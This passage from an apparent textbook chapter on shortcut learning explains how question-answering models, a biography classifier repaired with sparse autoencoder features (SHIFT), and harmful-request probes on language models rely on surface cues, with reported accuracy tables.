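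The table network also used the order of the table's rows as a shortcut. When asked which nation earned the most gold medals, it picked the first row, which was right only because the table was sorted by medals. Its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23% on a version of the test with altered tables.

For questions about paragraphs, the team studied 1,000 cases with a misleading sentence added to the text. The sentence led the network to a wrong answer in 37% of cases where it lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, and in 60% of the other cases.

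### Removing gender from a biography classifier

The calculation that scores input words can also score parts of the network. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* to remove a shortcut from a classifier built on the internal vectors of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They had trained the classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

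Single numbers in such vectors rarely have a clear meaning. Marks and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a vector x as a sum of a few features:

x = Σ f_i v_i + b + ε

Each v_i is a fixed direction that ideally stands for one concept, and f_i is how strongly it is present, which is zero for most features. The vector b is constant, and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to capture. The repair, called SHIFT, has four steps:

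1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were set to zero, using integrated gradients with the feature's strength in place of a word's embedding. This left 67 influential features.
2. Inspect the texts that activate each feature most strongly and the tokens whose probabilities it affects, and judge whether the feature is relevant to the profession. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.
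3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original biographies with those features still switched off.

They tested the resulting classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column shows how often the predictions matched gender, with "professor" counted as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50%.

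| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The repaired classifier was nearly as good as one trained on balanced data, although SHIFT never used a biography of a female professor or a male nurse. Removing the features also confirmed that the original classifier had relied on gender. This result depended on the autoencoder. Individual neurons were too hard to interpret for anyone to judge their relevance, and accuracy on professions reached only 75.5% even when the team used the balanced labels to choose 55 neurons to remove.

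Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove shortcuts that nobody has identified beforehand. This experiment is an easy test of this claim, because they had planted the gender cue themselves and gender is easy to recognise in a list of texts.

Later work has automated or simplified parts of the procedure. *SAEBench* (2025) turned the biography test into a benchmark for autoencoders. A program selects gender-related features and measures how much removing them helps. This tests how cleanly an autoencoder separates a known cue, but not the search for an unknown one. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) ranks features with a sparse linear classifier, but people still pick out those related to gender. On three language models, it was about as accurate as SHIFT and used fewer features and less computation.

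### Probes that track surface words

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to detect a concept, such as whether a request is harmful. Like any other classifier, a probe can learn shortcuts from its training data, so a probe that works well does not by itself show that the model represents the concept, even if the vectors come from a capable language model.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions and questions. The probes were over 98% accurate on new requests from the same datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually over 95% accurate, so the task required little understanding of harm. The probes' accuracy fell sharply on harmful requests from other datasets, in the worst cases to below 1%.

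Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o make the harmful requests, which come from the AdvBench dataset, harmless without changing their structure, for example by turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The table shows how often probes on two models gave the right answer, which is "harmful" for the first column and "harmless" for the other two.

| Model | Original (%) | Harmless, same structure (%) | Harmless, reworded (%) |
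|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The probes flagged most of the harmless versions until GPT-4o changed the phrasing as well, which shows that the probes relied heavily on phrasing. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words but vary in phrasing.

This failure may come from the training data rather than the models' vectors. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest itself, which also contains harmful prompts with the same alarming words. He measured the AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The probes reached 0.88 to 0.93 on kinds of prompt left out of training, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text.

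On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes' advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes flagged almost no ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

In a more favourable example, *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses probes to predict what capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were 12 to 23 percentage points more accurate than word counts, depending on which of three properties they predicted. But they got all three right for only 60% of these queries.

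These experiments show what information a probe can extract from a language model, but the model may not use that information. None of them changed the internal vectors to see whether the model behaved differently.

### Naming a cue and removing it

Cues in text are usually easier to name than cues in pictures. Ribeiro and colleagues showed LIME explanations of the newsgroup classifier to crowd workers with no training in machine learning, who marked words it should not use. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so cleaning a classifier over three successive rounds took just under 11 minutes of work. The workers removed about 200 words per classifier, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of them. The retrained classifiers did better on web pages. Nobody could make such a list for the scattered pixels in CIFAR-10. Even "snow" is only an approximate name, because the husky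 classifier also responded to other light backgrounds.

Removing a cue is often easier in images than in text. Cutting the tag from the corner of a photo leaves the horse intact, and a program can place the same bird in front of a forest or a lake. Deleting a word can break the sentence or change the correct label, as with "not". An editor can replace one name with another without harm, but gender in a biography may show in the first name, every pronoun and words such as "actress", which all have to be changed consistently. Switching off internal features avoids editing the text, but it requires an autoencoder that has isolated the cue and a person who recognises it.
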